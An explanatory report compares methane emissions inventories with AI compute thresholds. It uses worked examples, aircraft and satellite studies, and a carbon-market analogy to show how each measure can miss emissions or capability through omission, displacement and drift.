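# What methane inventories and AI compute thresholds fail to count

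## How methane inventories and compute thresholds count

A methane inventory is an estimate of how much methane a country, company or industry releases in a year. Methane is the main component of natural gas and a strong greenhouse gas, and governments report their national totals to the United Nations. A compute threshold is an amount of computing power, or "compute", set in regulations on artificial intelligence (AI). A developer who uses more than that amount to train a model takes on legal duties, such as publishing safety documentation, that developers of smaller models do not have.

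Both measures are proxies for things officials cannot observe directly. Officials estimate methane emissions by counting equipment because they cannot monitor every valve in a gas field. AI regulators count the arithmetic operations used to train a model, since no test yet reliably shows how much harm it could do.

From the 2010s on, researchers checked methane inventories by flying instruments over oil and gas fields, and later by using satellites, and found that the inventories had missed a few very large leaks. Compute thresholds entered legislation only in 2024, and no comparable check exists for them. Meanwhile, AI developers have drawn more of their models' abilities from further training after the first big run, computation while a model is in use, and the software around it.

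### Counting methane

Most inventories are bottom-up, which means that a compiler adds up sources one kind at a time. For most kinds the compiler measures nothing. Instead, the compiler takes the activity data (the number of units of some activity, such as wells, valves or tonnes of gas) and multiplies it by an emission factor, the average emission per unit:

$$\text{emissions} = \text{activity data} \times \text{emission factor}$$

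Suppose a region has 10,000 gas wells and the average well releases 2 tonnes of methane a year. The inventory figure for the wells is 10,000 × 2 = 20,000 tonnes a year. The compiler repeats the calculation for each segment of the industry, from drilling to kitchen stoves, and adds the results.

The method comes from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science and writes the guidelines for national inventories. For oil and gas, *Fugitive Emissions* (Boettcher, Garg and colleagues, 2019) sorts the options into three tiers. Tier 1 is the formula above with a default factor from a published table, usually applied to throughput, the quantity of oil or gas passing through a segment. Inventories use throughput for convenience, because figures for production, trade and consumption are often the only oil and gas statistics that countries keep consistently.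 Boettcher and colleagues concede that emissions may depend more on other things, such as pipeline length. They warn that a Tier 1 figure can easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more, and they call the method a last resort.

Tier 2 keeps the formula but replaces the default factor with one the country has worked out itself, for example from its own measurement programme. In Tier 3 the compiler estimates emissions facility by facility, using lists of the equipment at each site, local analyses of the gas and records of accidents. The choice of tier depends largely on the available data, so two countries with identical gas fields can report quite different totals.

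The IPCC uses "fugitive emissions" to cover venting, flaring and leaks. Venting is the deliberate release of gas, for instance when operators empty a pipe before repairs or drive instruments with pressurised gas instead of compressed air. Flaring burns gas that operators cannot sell or use, which turns most of the methane into carbon dioxide, a much weaker greenhouse gas tonne for tonne. Leaks are unintentional releases through valves, connectors, flanges and open-ended lines.

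Compilers typically assume that flares at production sites burn 98% of the gas, so for every 100 tonnes of methane piped to a flare, they record 2 tonnes as released. If the flame has gone out, all 100 tonnes are released.

The IPCC's categories include one for anomalous leak events. Boettcher and colleagues give the example of the Aliso Canyon leak of 2015–2016, when a gas storage well in California failed. Tier 3 data also include well blowouts and pipeline ruptures, but only those that someone has noticed and reported. A large unnoticed leak at an unattended site can be counted only through the average factor, and only if the sample behind that average included leaks of that size often enough.

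A top-down estimate is based on measurements of methane in the air. In the simplest version, an aircraft measures methane upwind and downwind of a gas field, and researchers use the difference and the wind speed to calculate how many tonnes per hour the field emits. The calculation does not use well counts or emission factors, so errors in them cannot affect the result. Because the estimate is independent in this way, a gap between it and the inventory total is informative.

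Atmospheric measurements are an imperfect independent check on inventories. The air also holds methane from cattle, landfills and wetlands, so researchers have to decide how much came from the gas industry. Some satellite methods start from an existing inventory and correct it against the measurements, so their results depend partly on the inventory being tested. Every instrument also has a detection limit, the smallest emission rate it can reliably detect.

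### Counting compute

AI compute thresholds count floating-point operations, or FLOPs. A FLOP is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that chips use for decimals. A large AI model is a network of billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, and training means adjusting them.

An AI model uses compute in stages. In pre-training, the first large run, the model learns to predict text and other data. In post-training, the developer adjusts the model further, often with reinforcement learning, which scores the model's outputs and reinforces the ones that score well. After release, the model performs more operations each time someone asks it a question, and engineers call these inference-time compute. A user may also reach the model through a scaffold (or harness), which is software that gives it tools, memory, repeated attempts or several cooperating copies.

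Like an inventory figure, the total for a training run is a product. Take 10,000 chips, let each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, and run them for 29 days, or about 2.5 million seconds:

$$10^{4} \times (4 \times 10^{14}) \times (2.5 \times 10^{6}) = 10^{25}\ \text{FLOP}$$

These round numbers were chosen to match the EU threshold. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in 2025, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶. On paper, both totals include some post-training as well as pre-training.

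While legislators were drafting these rules, models trained with more compute were generally more capable. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim, 2024) bases its case for using compute on that correlation and on several practical advantages. Compute can be measured, whereas assessing dangerous abilities is a matter of opinion. Developers know roughly how much compute a run will use before training, so duties can begin early. Outsiders can check the amount because the chips' owners have records of who used them and for how long. For these reasons, Heim considers compute the best available first filter for picking out models that deserve closer study, but he is explicit that it is an imperfect proxy for risk and that regulators should update the thresholds and add other metrics.

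*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues that capability is an imperfect proxy for risk and compute is only a proxy for capability, so a compute figure should never determine whether a risky activity may go ahead.

Inventory compilers use emission factors to convert a count of wells into tonnes of methane. AI regulators have no agreed factor for converting FLOP into capability, let alone harm, and the ratio shifts whenever developers find a more efficient way to train. A compute threshold is in effect a cutoff applied to activity data alone. This makes it a more modest measure than an inventory, and its errors are harder to detect. A survey can show how many tonnes an inventory missed, but a threshold produces no total to check, and its only possible error is to put a model on the wrong side of the cutoff.

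### Permits for compute

In the February 2026 World Economic Forum article *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, Christoph proposes regulating large training runs as the European Union regulates industrial carbon dioxide. He is a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, according to the World Economic Forum's profile page, *Joel Christoph*, and works on market-based tools for AI governance.

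Christoph's model is the EU's emissions trading system, which began in 2005. Regulators cap total emissions, hand out or sell permits that add up to the cap, and let companies trade them, so the companies that can cut emissions most cheaply make most of the cuts. At first regulators issued too many permits, and the price collapsed. They later tightened the cap, and emissions under the scheme have fallen by roughly 47%, though he does not separate the effect of the cap from other causes, such as cheaper renewable power.

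For AI, a regulator would first define which training runs count as high-stakes, using compute thresholds and other signals of capability. It would cap the total compute available for these runs in a given period and issue permits in units of compute, which developers could trade. Independent evaluators would set a risk multiplier for each developer. For example, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need permits for 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP at a multiplier of 0.8, and for 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 1.5 (these figures are illustrative, as the article gives none). Better safeguards would lower the multiplier and make a run cheaper. Random audits and escalating penalties would deter cheating, and money from permit auctions could pay for audit capacity in countries that have none.

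All of this depends on an honest count, which Christoph thinks is possible for compute. Cloud providers already meter, log and bill it by the hour. He argues that judging what a model can do is subjective, while compute is a physical quantity that outsiders can verify, much as they can measure carbon emissions at the smokestack.

Compute may not be easier to count than emissions. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, wrote in an undated commentary that carbon had accounting standards while compute had no generally accepted one. It said that large companies each kept their own records, many software tools estimated compute instead of measuring it, and developers who reported a final training run usually left out the earlier runs. Some of this may have changed since. But even when a meter in a data centre records chip-hours, somebody, often the developer, still has to decide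 which chip-hours belong to which model. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by UN advisers, notes that recent rules in the EU, the United States and China rely on self-reporting, and holds that self-reporting does not replace outside verification.

Christoph writes that "compute is not harm" and advises against pushing the analogy too far. He sees permits as one layer among several, alongside evaluations, incident reports and rules for particular applications. He expects problems with deciding which runs qualify as high-stakes, with developers who split up their workloads to stay below a threshold, and with monitoring that could turn into government surveillance of private research. He regards these as design problems, similar to the trade-offs bank regulators accept in risk-weighted capital rules, and thinks imperfect pricing is still better than none.

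The smokestack is a good model for counting carbon dioxide from a power station, but not leaked methane. A power station burns a known quantity of fuel, and nearly all the carbon in it leaves as carbon dioxide through one chimney. The operator can measure emissions there or calculate them from the fuel bill, because the emission factor is fixed by chemistry. Methane seeps or blasts out of worn seals, cracked pipes and open tank hatches at unplanned places and times, and its emission factor is a statistical average over equipment in every state of repair. Boettcher and colleagues note that even some measurable sources, such as tanks, are hard to reach or dangerous to approach.

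The carbon analogy contains two quite different counting problems. A big pre-training run in a single data centre resembles the power station. It is much less clear whether the rest of what makes a model capable resembles the gas field, and the smokestack comparison leaves out that question.

### Leakage, and three ways out of a count

Carbon accountants have long dealt with activity that escapes a count by moving elsewhere. They call it leakage, though the term has nothing to do with leaking valves. *Activity-Shifting Leakage*, a glossary entry from UN-REDD, the UN programme on forest carbon, gives the example of a plantation that displaces farmers, who then clear the forest next door. The project's accounts show a gain in stored carbon, but the new clearing cancels some or all of it. This counts as activity-shifting leakage because the project directly causes the carbon-emitting activity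 to move outside its boundary.

The UN climate convention (UNFCCC) uses a wider definition of leakage in its rules for carbon credits under the Paris Agreement, *Addressing leakage in mechanism methodologies* (2025). The definition covers any change in human-caused emissions or removals that is attributable to an activity but occurs outside its boundary, including changes that work through supply and demand. Project developers must identify possible sources of leakage, including those in other countries, avoid or minimise them, and subtract what remains. If the net effect of leakage is good for the climate, they must record it as zero.

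A Verra module for tree-planting projects also separates activity-shifting leakage, where the original land user moves elsewhere, from market leakage, where other producers meet the demand. For activity-shifting leakage, Verra's *VCS Program Definitions* (2025) provides for a "leakage belt", an area around the project where Verra expects the displaced activity to occur.

Leakage in this sense covers only activity that moved because of the project. Methane inventories and compute thresholds can miss things in other ways, so this report uses three labels to distinguish the cases.

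- **Omission** is activity that the measure never counted: a tank hatch stands open for a month at a remote well site, and the inventory for that year contains only the average tank.
- **Displacement** is activity that moved because of the measure, or because of the duties attached to it: a developer splits one training run into several so that each falls below the legal line.
- **Drift** is activity that moved for other reasons while the measure stayed put: developers let models compute for longer on each question because the answers improve, and a threshold set on training does not register the change.

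Displacement is the closest equivalent to activity-shifting leakage, but it has a different cause. A forest project causes leakage by physically changing who uses the land, whereas an inventory or threshold causes displacement through the count itself and any burden that comes with being counted.

Distinguishing omission, displacement and drift matters because they need different remedies. Better instruments can fix an omission but do little about displacement, since a firm that wants to stay uncounted will adapt to them too. Drift calls for a new measure rather than penalties for evasion, because nobody has evaded anything.

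Displacement and drift can look identical because in both, activity that was once counted no longer is. They differ in whether the change would have happened without the measure. Verra can draw a belt on a map because displaced farmers usually do not go far, but computation can move to another continent within hours. For compute, the better evidence is indirect and comes from whether the shift began before the rule did and whether developers beyond the rule's reach made the same shift.

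## Why average leak rates missed the largest leaks in US oil and gas

The US methane inventory omitted the big leaks, though nobody had moved them out of the count. Most came from equipment that the inventory included, but it assigned that equipment an average leak rate that was too low.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) compiles the inventory from the bottom up each year, using emission factors based on field crews' measurements of individual valves, seals and other parts. Rutherford, Sherwin and colleagues (2021), in *Closing the methane gap in US oil and natural gas production emissions*, list more than a hundred kinds of source for oil and gas production alone, and note that many of the data sets behind the factors date from the 1990s. The country has about a million active wells, so crews can measure only a small sample of the equipment.

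### A sample of thirty sites

Take a region with 1,000 well sites. At 990 of them everything works, and each emits 1 kg of methane an hour. Something has broken at the other ten, and each of those emits 200 kg an hour. The true total is

$$990 \times 1 + 10 \times 200 = 2{,}990\ \text{kg an hour}$$

and the ten broken sites produce two thirds of it.

A research team now measures 30 sites picked at random. The chance that the first one works properly is 990 in 1,000. If it does, the chance for the second is 989 in 999, and so on down to the thirtieth:

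$$\frac{990}{1000} \times \frac{989}{999} \times \cdots \times \frac{961}{971} \approx 0.74$$

In about 74% of such surveys, the team visits no broken sites. It records 1 kg at every stop, so the emission factor is 1 kg per site and the inventory total is 1,000 kg, a third of actual emissions.

In another 23% of surveys the team finds exactly one broken site. The average is then (29 + 200) ÷ 30, or about 7.6 kg, which makes the inventory total about 7,600 kg, two and a half times too high. No sample of 30 can give a total near 2,990 kg. Over many surveys the high and low results would average out to the right figure, because random sampling is unbiased. But a compiler often has only one survey for a given kind of equipment, and that survey will probably be low. A low survey will also look reliable, because thirty identical readings give an estimated uncertainty of zero.

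To have a 95% chance of finding even one broken site, the team would have to visit about 260 of the 1,000.

All this assumes that the team can measure any site it chooses. Usually it needs the operator's permission to get on site, and the resulting errors don't cancel out. Alvarez, Zavala-Araiza and colleagues (2018), in *Assessment of Methane Emissions from the U.S. Oil and Gas Supply Chain*, think it plausible that operators with cleaner sites agree more readily, and that workers take more care, or fix things, when they know a measurement team is coming. If the owners of the ten broken sites all refuse, the team can measure all the other 990 and still get 1,000 kg. Alvarez and colleagues say the size of this bias is very hard to determine.

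### How lopsided real leaks are

The best evidence on how the sizes of measured leaks are distributed comes from *Methane Leaks from Natural Gas Systems Follow Extreme Distributions* (2016), by Brandt, Heath and Cooley. They collected the 17 public studies they could find that listed individual measurements, and added one set of measurements that companies had reported to the EPA. This gave them about 15,000 emission rates, some for single devices and some for whole facilities.

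Brandt and colleagues defined super-emitters as the largest 5% of leaks in a category. In the median data set, those leaks released more than half of the gas. The top 5% of sites in the worked example release 68%, so the example is somewhat more lopsided than is typical. Since surveys typically find that only 0.5% to 2% of components leak measurably, they estimate that fewer than one component in a thousand is a super-emitter. The distribution of leak sizes was more extreme than those of rainfall, investment losses or American incomes, though less extreme than that of flood insurance claims.

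The EPA knew that leaks were uneven. Its uncertainty estimate for the inventory assumed a log-normal distribution, a skewed distribution in which the logarithm of leak size follows a bell curve. This gave a range of −19% to +30% around the sector's total. Brandt and colleagues tested 34 device-level data sets, and 33 differed from their best-fitting log-normal curves at the 5% significance level. The largest leaks in samples drawn from the fitted curves were consistently smaller than those in the real data. The EPA's range was therefore probably too narrow, mostly at the upper end.

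Taking more measurements reduces the uncertainty in an average leak rate less than one would expect. Resampling one of the larger data sets showed that the uncertainty stayed wide even beyond 1,000 measurements. Pooling studies is not an easy solution either. Seven studies measured leaks from threaded pipe connections, and in 20 of the 21 possible pairings, the two sets of results did not look like samples from the same population. An emission factor from one gas field may therefore be wrong for another.

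Brandt and colleagues used every leak rate as reported. They mention evidence that a widely used instrument underestimates leaks in some conditions. If it does so for large leaks, the real distribution is even more lopsided. They also could not say how long large leaks last or what usually causes them. Brandt, Heath and Cooley presented the work at an EPA workshop on the inventory in June 2017.

### Malfunctions and missing tanks

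Some large releases happen by design. Operators vent gas when they clear liquid out of a well to restore its flow, and gas bubbles out of oil when it enters a tank at lower pressure. Zavala-Araiza, Alvarez and colleagues (2017), in *Super-emitters in natural gas infrastructure are caused by abnormal process conditions*, checked whether such routine events could explain the high emitters in the Barnett Shale, a gas region in Texas. They simulated every component on the region's production sites and added up the emissions. The total was two thirds of the estimate from independent measurements of whole sites. Routine releases were less than a tenth as frequent as they would need to be to explain the difference, so Zavala-Araiza and colleagues attributed it to malfunctions.

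An aerial survey with infrared cameras supports the same conclusion. Alvarez and colleagues report that the crew looked at about 8,000 production sites in seven regions and saw large plumes at about 4% of them. The cameras could detect only leaks above roughly 3 to 10 kg an hour, several times what the average site emits. Tank hatches and vents accounted for 90% of the sightings. The crew saw no plumes from gas-driven controllers or equipment leaks, the two largest sources in the EPA's inventory.

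Venting tanks are so hard to measure safely that even a crew that reached a broken site with hand instruments might not get a usable measurement.

Equipment counts are also unreliable, which limits the use of even accurate emission factors. Rutherford and colleagues had to rely on the same early-1990s data as the EPA for the number of valves and connectors on a typical piece of equipment. Tank counts are even less reliable. According to the journalist Jeff McMahon, the government assumed two to four tanks per well, and when Brandt's team asked North Dakota regulators for an exact figure, they learned that the information was on paper forms in six filing cabinets.

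### The gap with the EPA's figure

Alvarez and colleagues avoided most of these problems by measuring whole facilities from downwind, often with little or no warning to the operator. A reading from the road includes all the methane escaping, even from sources no one has listed. They extrapolated from these readings to the national supply chain, then compared the result with aircraft and tower estimates for nine production areas that supplied about a third of US gas. The two approaches differed by 11% on average (95% confidence interval −17% to +41%), so they agreed within the uncertainty.

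"Assessment of methane emissions from the U.S. oil and gas supply chain" estimates that the supply chain emitted 13 million tonnes of methane in 2015 (95% confidence interval 11.4 to 15.1 million), equal to 2.3% of the gas the country produced. The EPA's estimate was 8.1 million tonnes.

| Segment | Alvarez and colleagues (million tonnes, 2015) | EPA inventory (million tonnes, 2015) |
|---|---|---|
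| Production | 7.6 | 3.5 |
| Gathering | 2.6 | 2.3 |
| Processing | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Transmission and storage | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Local distribution | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| All segments, with oil refining and transport | 13 | 8.1 |

The low end of Alvarez and colleagues' range is about 20% above the high end of the EPA's. Most of the gap is in production. The local distribution figures match only because Alvarez and colleagues had too little data to make their own estimate and used the EPA's, which they expect to be too low.

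"Assessment of methane emissions from the U.S. oil and gas supply chain" (2018) tested whether old emission factors explained why the EPA's inventory was too low. Rebuilding the production inventory with recent component measurements gave a total within about 10% of the EPA's. The paper concludes that the sampling behind conventional inventories misses emissions from abnormal conditions, and that newer samples of the same kind will miss them too.

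Rutherford and colleagues accept the size of the gap but not this explanation. They also built their estimate from components, sampling at random from about 3,700 measurements in six studies so that rare large leaks were about as common in the simulated national fleet as in the data. They estimated methane emissions from onshore production at 6.6 million tonnes (6.1 to 7.1), compared with 3.6 million in the EPA's 2020 edition and close to what Alvarez and colleagues had found. The extra emissions came mainly from tanks (2.3 million tonnes) and equipment leaks (1.4 million), partly offset by lower estimates elsewhere. They concluded that counting components is not inherently flawed.

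The disagreement matters because one diagnosis calls for measuring whole sites and the other for better factors. Rutherford and colleagues showed that a component inventory can reach the right total, but their largest correction was for tanks, and all their tank measurements came from a single campaign around Fort Worth. Their confidence interval covers only the uncertainty from resampling their data, not the possibility that Fort Worth's tanks differ from North Dakota's. It seems that factors can work if enough broken tanks have been measured, and that nobody had measured enough.

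### Nearly a million measurements from the air

The largest survey so far is *US oil and gas system emissions from nearly one million aerial site measurements*, published in *Nature* in 2024 by Evan Sherwin of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and colleagues. WMHT (2024) reported that aircraft made 986,238 measurements over six regions that produce about half of the country's onshore oil and 29% of its gas. The team combined these measurements with ground data on wells, compressor stations, processing plants and pipelines.

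Sherwin and colleagues estimated that 2.95% of the gas produced in the regions they surveyed escapes as methane, against 1.01% in the EPA's estimates. Regional figures ranged from under 1% in Pennsylvania to nearly 10% in New Mexico. Sherwin told the Los Angeles Times (2024) that in most cases roughly 1% of sites gave off about half of the emissions. Brandt's top 5% refers to individual leaks, not sites, so the two shares cannot be compared directly.

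Sherwin's team did not calculate a national average, and the flights were in daytime, when emissions may be higher than at night, as KVIA reported. In the surveyed parts of Pennsylvania and Colorado, the team's estimates matched the EPA's or were lower, according to Technology Networks. The average factors appear to fit some places quite well. The team has also released *Data and code for correction to 'US oil and gas system emissions'*, but the numbers here are from the original publication.

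A simple loss rate can mislead because it attributes all the methane to gas production and ignores the oil from the same wells, as Johnson, Conrad and colleagues (2026) point out in *Methane by the Numbers*. An oil field that sells little gas can therefore have a high loss rate even if its equipment is no leakier than elsewhere. The Permian Basin, which New Mexico shares with Texas, is mainly an oil field, so part of the gap between nearly 10% and under 1% probably comes from how the rate is calculated.

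A separate aircraft campaign, MethaneAIR, flew over 12 regions in 2023 that produce about 70% of the onshore oil and gas in the United States outside Alaska. *Assessment of methane emissions from US onshore oil and gas production* (2026) puts emissions there at about 8 million tonnes a year, or 1.6% of gas production, roughly five times the EPA's figure. MethaneAIR found a lower loss rate than Sherwin's survey but a larger gap with the EPA, because the two teams compared their results with different EPA figures, presumably covering different parts of the industry. "Three times" and "five times" are therefore poor summaries of how wrong the inventory is.

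The studies are also not fully independent. Brandt co-wrote the 2018 and 2021 papers as well as his own, and Rutherford and Sherwin worked together on both the 2021 inventory and the 2024 survey. Still, every national or multi-region estimate here, whether based on road measurements, components or aircraft, is well above the EPA's. That the EPA's estimate is too low is about as certain as anything in this field, but how much too low is less certain.

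### What ground monitors find

Ground monitors and aircraft surveys have produced very different estimates of how much methane the largest leaks release. The International Energy Agency's *Recent insights from methane emissions studies* compares two recent results. In one study, fixed sensors continuously monitored 940 production facilities in seven US regions, and super-emitters, defined as sources releasing more than 100 kg an hour, accounted for only 10–20% of the methane. In the other, an aircraft repeatedly surveyed the New Mexico side of the Permian Basin and recorded more than 500 super-emitter events. That study attributed about half of the region's emissions to them, with a range of 37% to 73%.

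Part of the explanation is that instruments have different detection limits. Suppose an aircraft with a detection limit of 10 kg an hour flies over the 1,000 sites in the worked example and finds only ten plumes, totalling 2,000 kg an hour. Researchers then have to estimate emissions from the other 990 sites using ground data or a model. With the same aerial measurement, the large leaks make up 67% of the total if the researchers assume 1 kg an hour at each of those sites, and 40% if they assume 3 kg.

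The studies also covered different places and equipment. The New Mexico Permian has unusually high emissions, and the aircraft's share refers to the whole region, whereas the sensors were only at production facilities. Installing sensors on a site requires the operator's consent, so the selection problem arises again, because a company that installs continuous monitors probably also closes its tank hatches sooner.

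The word "super-emitter" refers to different leak sizes in different studies. Brandt and colleagues found that 90% of the emissions in their device-level data came from leaks above about 60 kg a day. That is 2.5 kg an hour, one fortieth of the 100 kg line in the sensor study. A leak of 20 kg an hour would be among the largest in Brandt's data but a small source in the IEA's comparison. So a few leaks can produce most of a gas field's methane even when most of it comes from sources that the IEA's comparison counts as small.

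Finally, measurements differ even when the release rate is known. The IEA describes a test in which researchers released methane at metered rates at five sites and measured it with satellites, aircraft, drones and ground sensors. The results differed by up to a factor of ten. For these reasons, no single estimate of the share of methane that comes from large leaks can hold for the whole country, and a policy that targeted only the largest plumes could miss most of the methane in some regions.

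### Why the official method persists

Rob Jackson, a Stanford climate scientist who was not involved in Sherwin's study, commented on it to the Associated Press (2024). He said researchers had been showing for more than a decade that the industry emits far more than companies or agencies admit, "and yet nothing changes."

*Emissions Omissions* (2025), by the legal scholar Leehi Yona, argues that emissions inventories can stay wrong even when nobody acts in bad faith, though it also gives examples of bad faith. Scientists estimate the world's total emissions from atmospheric data and models. Governments and companies keep inventories of their own emissions, which Yona calls ledgers, to show what they are responsible for and whether they are keeping their pledges. Climate scientists don't need the ledgers to know how much the planet is warming, so a ledger can stay wrong for years without affecting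 the science. According to Yona, scientific estimates of global emissions are at least 30% higher than the sum of what governments report.

An inventory that tracks progress also needs to use the same method every year. Yona treats consistency as a basic principle and cites California, which stopped counting road emissions from biofuels in 2018. Its transport emissions then appeared to fall when they would otherwise have risen. She also wants methods to keep up with the science. These aims conflict because an agency that corrects an emission factor that was too low must either recalculate every past year or report a jump in emissions that never happened.

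Whoever keeps an emissions inventory can also lose out by correcting it upwards. An official in British Columbia told Yona that if the province had to correct its accounting, "we wouldn't be clear-cutting old growth rainforest." This is one anonymous official talking about Canadian forests, so it proves little about the EPA, but it illustrates the incentive. Yona groups the remaining obstacles into historical, structural, and oversight and enforcement factors, and thinks accounting's dull, technical appearance protects it from scrutiny.

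A less suspicious reason for keeping the old method is that, unlike aircraft surveys, it breaks emissions down by type of equipment. Rutherford and colleagues point out that officials need this breakdown when they write rules, and that the UN climate convention recommends the same framework for national reports. Regulators cannot tell from a regional total measured by aircraft whether to write a rule for tanks or for compressors.

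Yona worries most that governments neglect the sources they leave out of their inventories. In the worked example, if operators repair all ten broken sites, real emissions fall from 2,990 kg an hour to 1,000. The inventory total is 1,000 both before and after the repairs, so the most effective way to cut emissions in that region earns no credit.

The EPA has revised parts of the inventory. It largely left out gathering, the network that carries raw gas from wells to processing plants, until field teams measured it. By the 2017 edition, it estimated 2.3 million tonnes for that segment, close to Alvarez and colleagues' figure. But the 2021 edition lowered the estimate for 2015, which widened the gap with Alvarez and colleagues from 60% to 70%, according to *Methane emissions from US low production oil and natural gas well sites*.

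The EPA also updated its Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program, which is separate from the national inventory and collects emissions reports from large facilities. The Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), an advocacy group, called the plans an important step and asked for more. But in September 2025, the EPA proposed to end the program for most industries and suspend most oil and gas reporting until 2034. None of these changes stopped the EPA from multiplying averages by counts, and the MethaneAIR assessment, published in 2026, still found the EPA's figure several times too low.

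## What satellites found and how governments responded

Aircraft surveys are expensive and need permission to fly, and the ones described so far took place in the United States. Researchers using satellites can measure gas fields in Turkmenistan or Algeria without permission. Since 2018, TROPOMI, an instrument on a European satellite, has given them daily methane maps of most of the world. They have used these maps to find single leaks of more than 25 tonnes an hour and to check the methane reports that 161 countries made to the UN. Many of the reports were too low, and a good number were too high. Governments have been slow to act on these findings.

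### From infrared light to tonnes per hour

Methane absorbs infrared light at particular wavelengths, so it removes some of the sunlight that passes down through the atmosphere, reflects off the ground and travels back up to a satellite. A spectrometer on the satellite splits the light into narrow bands, and the bands that methane absorbs are darker when there is more methane along the path. MethaneSAT, which EDF and its partners operated from March 2024 to June 2025, used wavelengths between 1,598 and 1,683 nanometres.

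Haze and uneven ground also change how far the light travels, which could look like extra or missing methane. *Surveying methane point-source super-emissions across oil and gas basins with MethaneSAT* (Guanter, Roger and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team corrected for this with carbon dioxide, which absorbs light in the same part of the spectrum and varies little in concentration from place to place. Dividing the methane signal by the carbon dioxide signal cancels most of the error, because the change in distance affects both signals similarly. The result is the average methane concentration in the column of air between the ground and the top of the atmosphere, normally about 1,900 parts per billion (ppb).

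To turn extra ppb into kilograms, one needs the weight of the air. About 10,300 kg of air sits above each square metre of ground at sea level, and a methane molecule weighs 16/29 as much as an average air molecule. One additional ppb of methane is therefore

$$10{,}300 \times \frac{16}{29} \times 10^{-9} \approx 5.7 \times 10^{-6}\ \text{kg per square metre}$$

or 5.7 milligrams. The last step brings in the wind, which carries the gas away as fast as the leak supplies it:

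$$\text{emission rate} = \text{extra methane per square metre} \times \text{plume width} \times \text{wind speed}$$

Suppose a plume is 1,000 metres wide, adds an average of 50 ppb of methane to the air column and drifts in a wind of 3 metres a second. Each ppb is equivalent to 5.7 milligrams of methane per square metre, so the plume contains an extra 50 × 5.7 = 285 milligrams per square metre. The leak therefore releases 0.000285 × 1,000 × 3 ≈ 0.86 kg a second, or about 3.1 tonnes an hour.

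Wind speed is usually the least certain number in these estimates. It normally comes from a weather model because nobody is at the site to measure it, and a wind speed 30% too high makes the estimated leak 30% too large. Real plumes also bend and break up. For MethaneSAT, Guanter and colleagues drew a series of growing boxes around each plume and calculated how much methane the wind carried across the edges. They had tested the method with the aircraft version of the instrument, using releases of known size.

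Estimating a whole region's emissions takes a different calculation, because methane from thousands of small sources blurs together instead of forming separate plumes. Williams, Benmergui and colleagues (2026), in *Methane intensity and emissions across major oil and gas basins*, divided each region into squares 4 km wide. For each measurement, a model traced the winds back up to 28 hours to find which squares the air had crossed. A statistical program then estimated the emission rates, one per square, that best reproduced all the measured columns, allowing for methane blowing in from up to 300 km outside the region. The resulting total covers all sources, including cattle and landfills. To split it between industries, Williams and colleagues used existing inventories and plumes located by another satellite, so the oil and gas share depends partly on the kind of inventory that the satellite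 measurements were meant to check.

### Mappers and plume imagers

The smallest leak an instrument can detect depends heavily on its pixel size. Each TROPOMI pixel covers about 7 by 5.5 km. If the 3.1-tonne plume from the example spreads over a pixel 7 km wide, the 50 ppb averages out to about 7 ppb, within TROPOMI's ordinary noise of 5 to 10 ppb. An instrument with pixels 25 to 30 metres wide can measure the same gas near the source, where the plume might be 100 metres across and add 500 ppb.

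Specialists distinguish area mappers, such as TROPOMI, from point-source imagers, such as GHGSat's satellites or Tanager-1, whose data the non-profit Carbon Mapper analyses. Mappers cover wide areas and detect the combined emissions of many small sources, but they usually cannot identify which site is responsible. Imagers can trace a plume to a single facility, but they cover only a small area at a time and detect little or none of the diffuse emissions. MethaneSAT was intended to fill the gap between the two.

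| Instrument | Coverage | Smallest source it can typically detect |
|---|---|---|
| TROPOMI | Whole world, daily | About 25,000 kg an hour |
| Sentinel-2 | Repeat images, searched at known sites | About 2,000 kg an hour |
| MethaneSAT | Strips about 200 km wide | About 1,300 kg an hour on average, 500 in the best conditions |
| Tanager-1 | Selected targets | About 100 kg an hour |

These detection limits depend on the ground and the wind. Bright desert reflects plenty of light, and gas piles up over the source in a gentle wind, so leaks in Turkmenistan are easier to spot than leaks of the same size over dark forest. The IEA's figure for Tanager-1 is the emission rate that the instrument detects nine times out of ten.

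A gas field with 250 leaks, each emitting 100 kg an hour (the IEA's threshold for a super-emitter), would emit as much methane as the smallest single source TROPOMI can detect. But TROPOMI would show only a region with somewhat raised methane.

### The largest leaks in the world

Lauvaux, Giron and colleagues (2021), in *Global Assessment of Oil and Gas Methane Ultra-Emitters*, ran an automatic plume detector over TROPOMI images from 2019 and 2020. They kept plumes that raised methane by more than 25 ppb over several pixels, which corresponds to around 25 tonnes an hour, and called the sources "ultra-emitters". They found more than 1,800 plumes, about 1,200 of them from oil and gas, along major pipelines and over most of the largest producing basins. The largest sources released several hundred tonnes an hour, and their plumes stretched for hundreds of kilometres.

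TROPOMI passes over a place about once a day, so an annual total depends on assumptions about emissions between passes. If a plume appeared on consecutive days, Lauvaux and colleagues assumed that the leak had lasted 24 hours each day. Otherwise they inferred the duration from the plume's length, since a 100 km plume in a wind of 20 km an hour must have taken at least five hours to form. They then scaled the result up for days when cloud or haze hid the ground. To test this scaling, they discarded data from Turkmenistan until its coverage was as poor as in the worst-covered country, and the adjusted estimate stayed within 2% of the original. This supports the adjustment for missing days but doesn't test the assumed durations.

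*Global assessment of oil and gas methane ultra-emitters*, as published in *Science* in 2022, estimates that these releases total about 8 million tonnes a year, equivalent to 8–12% of the methane from oil and gas production worldwide. The EPA's inventory listed about the same amount for the entire US oil and gas supply chain in 2015. According to Lauvaux and colleagues, current inventories do not include these releases. Counting them would roughly double the oil and gas emissions in Turkmenistan's inventory, add 10–20% in Russia, Iran and Kazakhstan, and add about 5% in the United States.

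The American figure leaves out the Permian Basin, where many small and medium leaks sit too close together for TROPOMI to separate. Lauvaux and colleagues also left out offshore platforms because the instrument could not detect them. Science News reported that cloud kept Canada and the equatorial tropics out of the survey, so a country may have no dots on the ultra-emitter map simply because of cloud cover.

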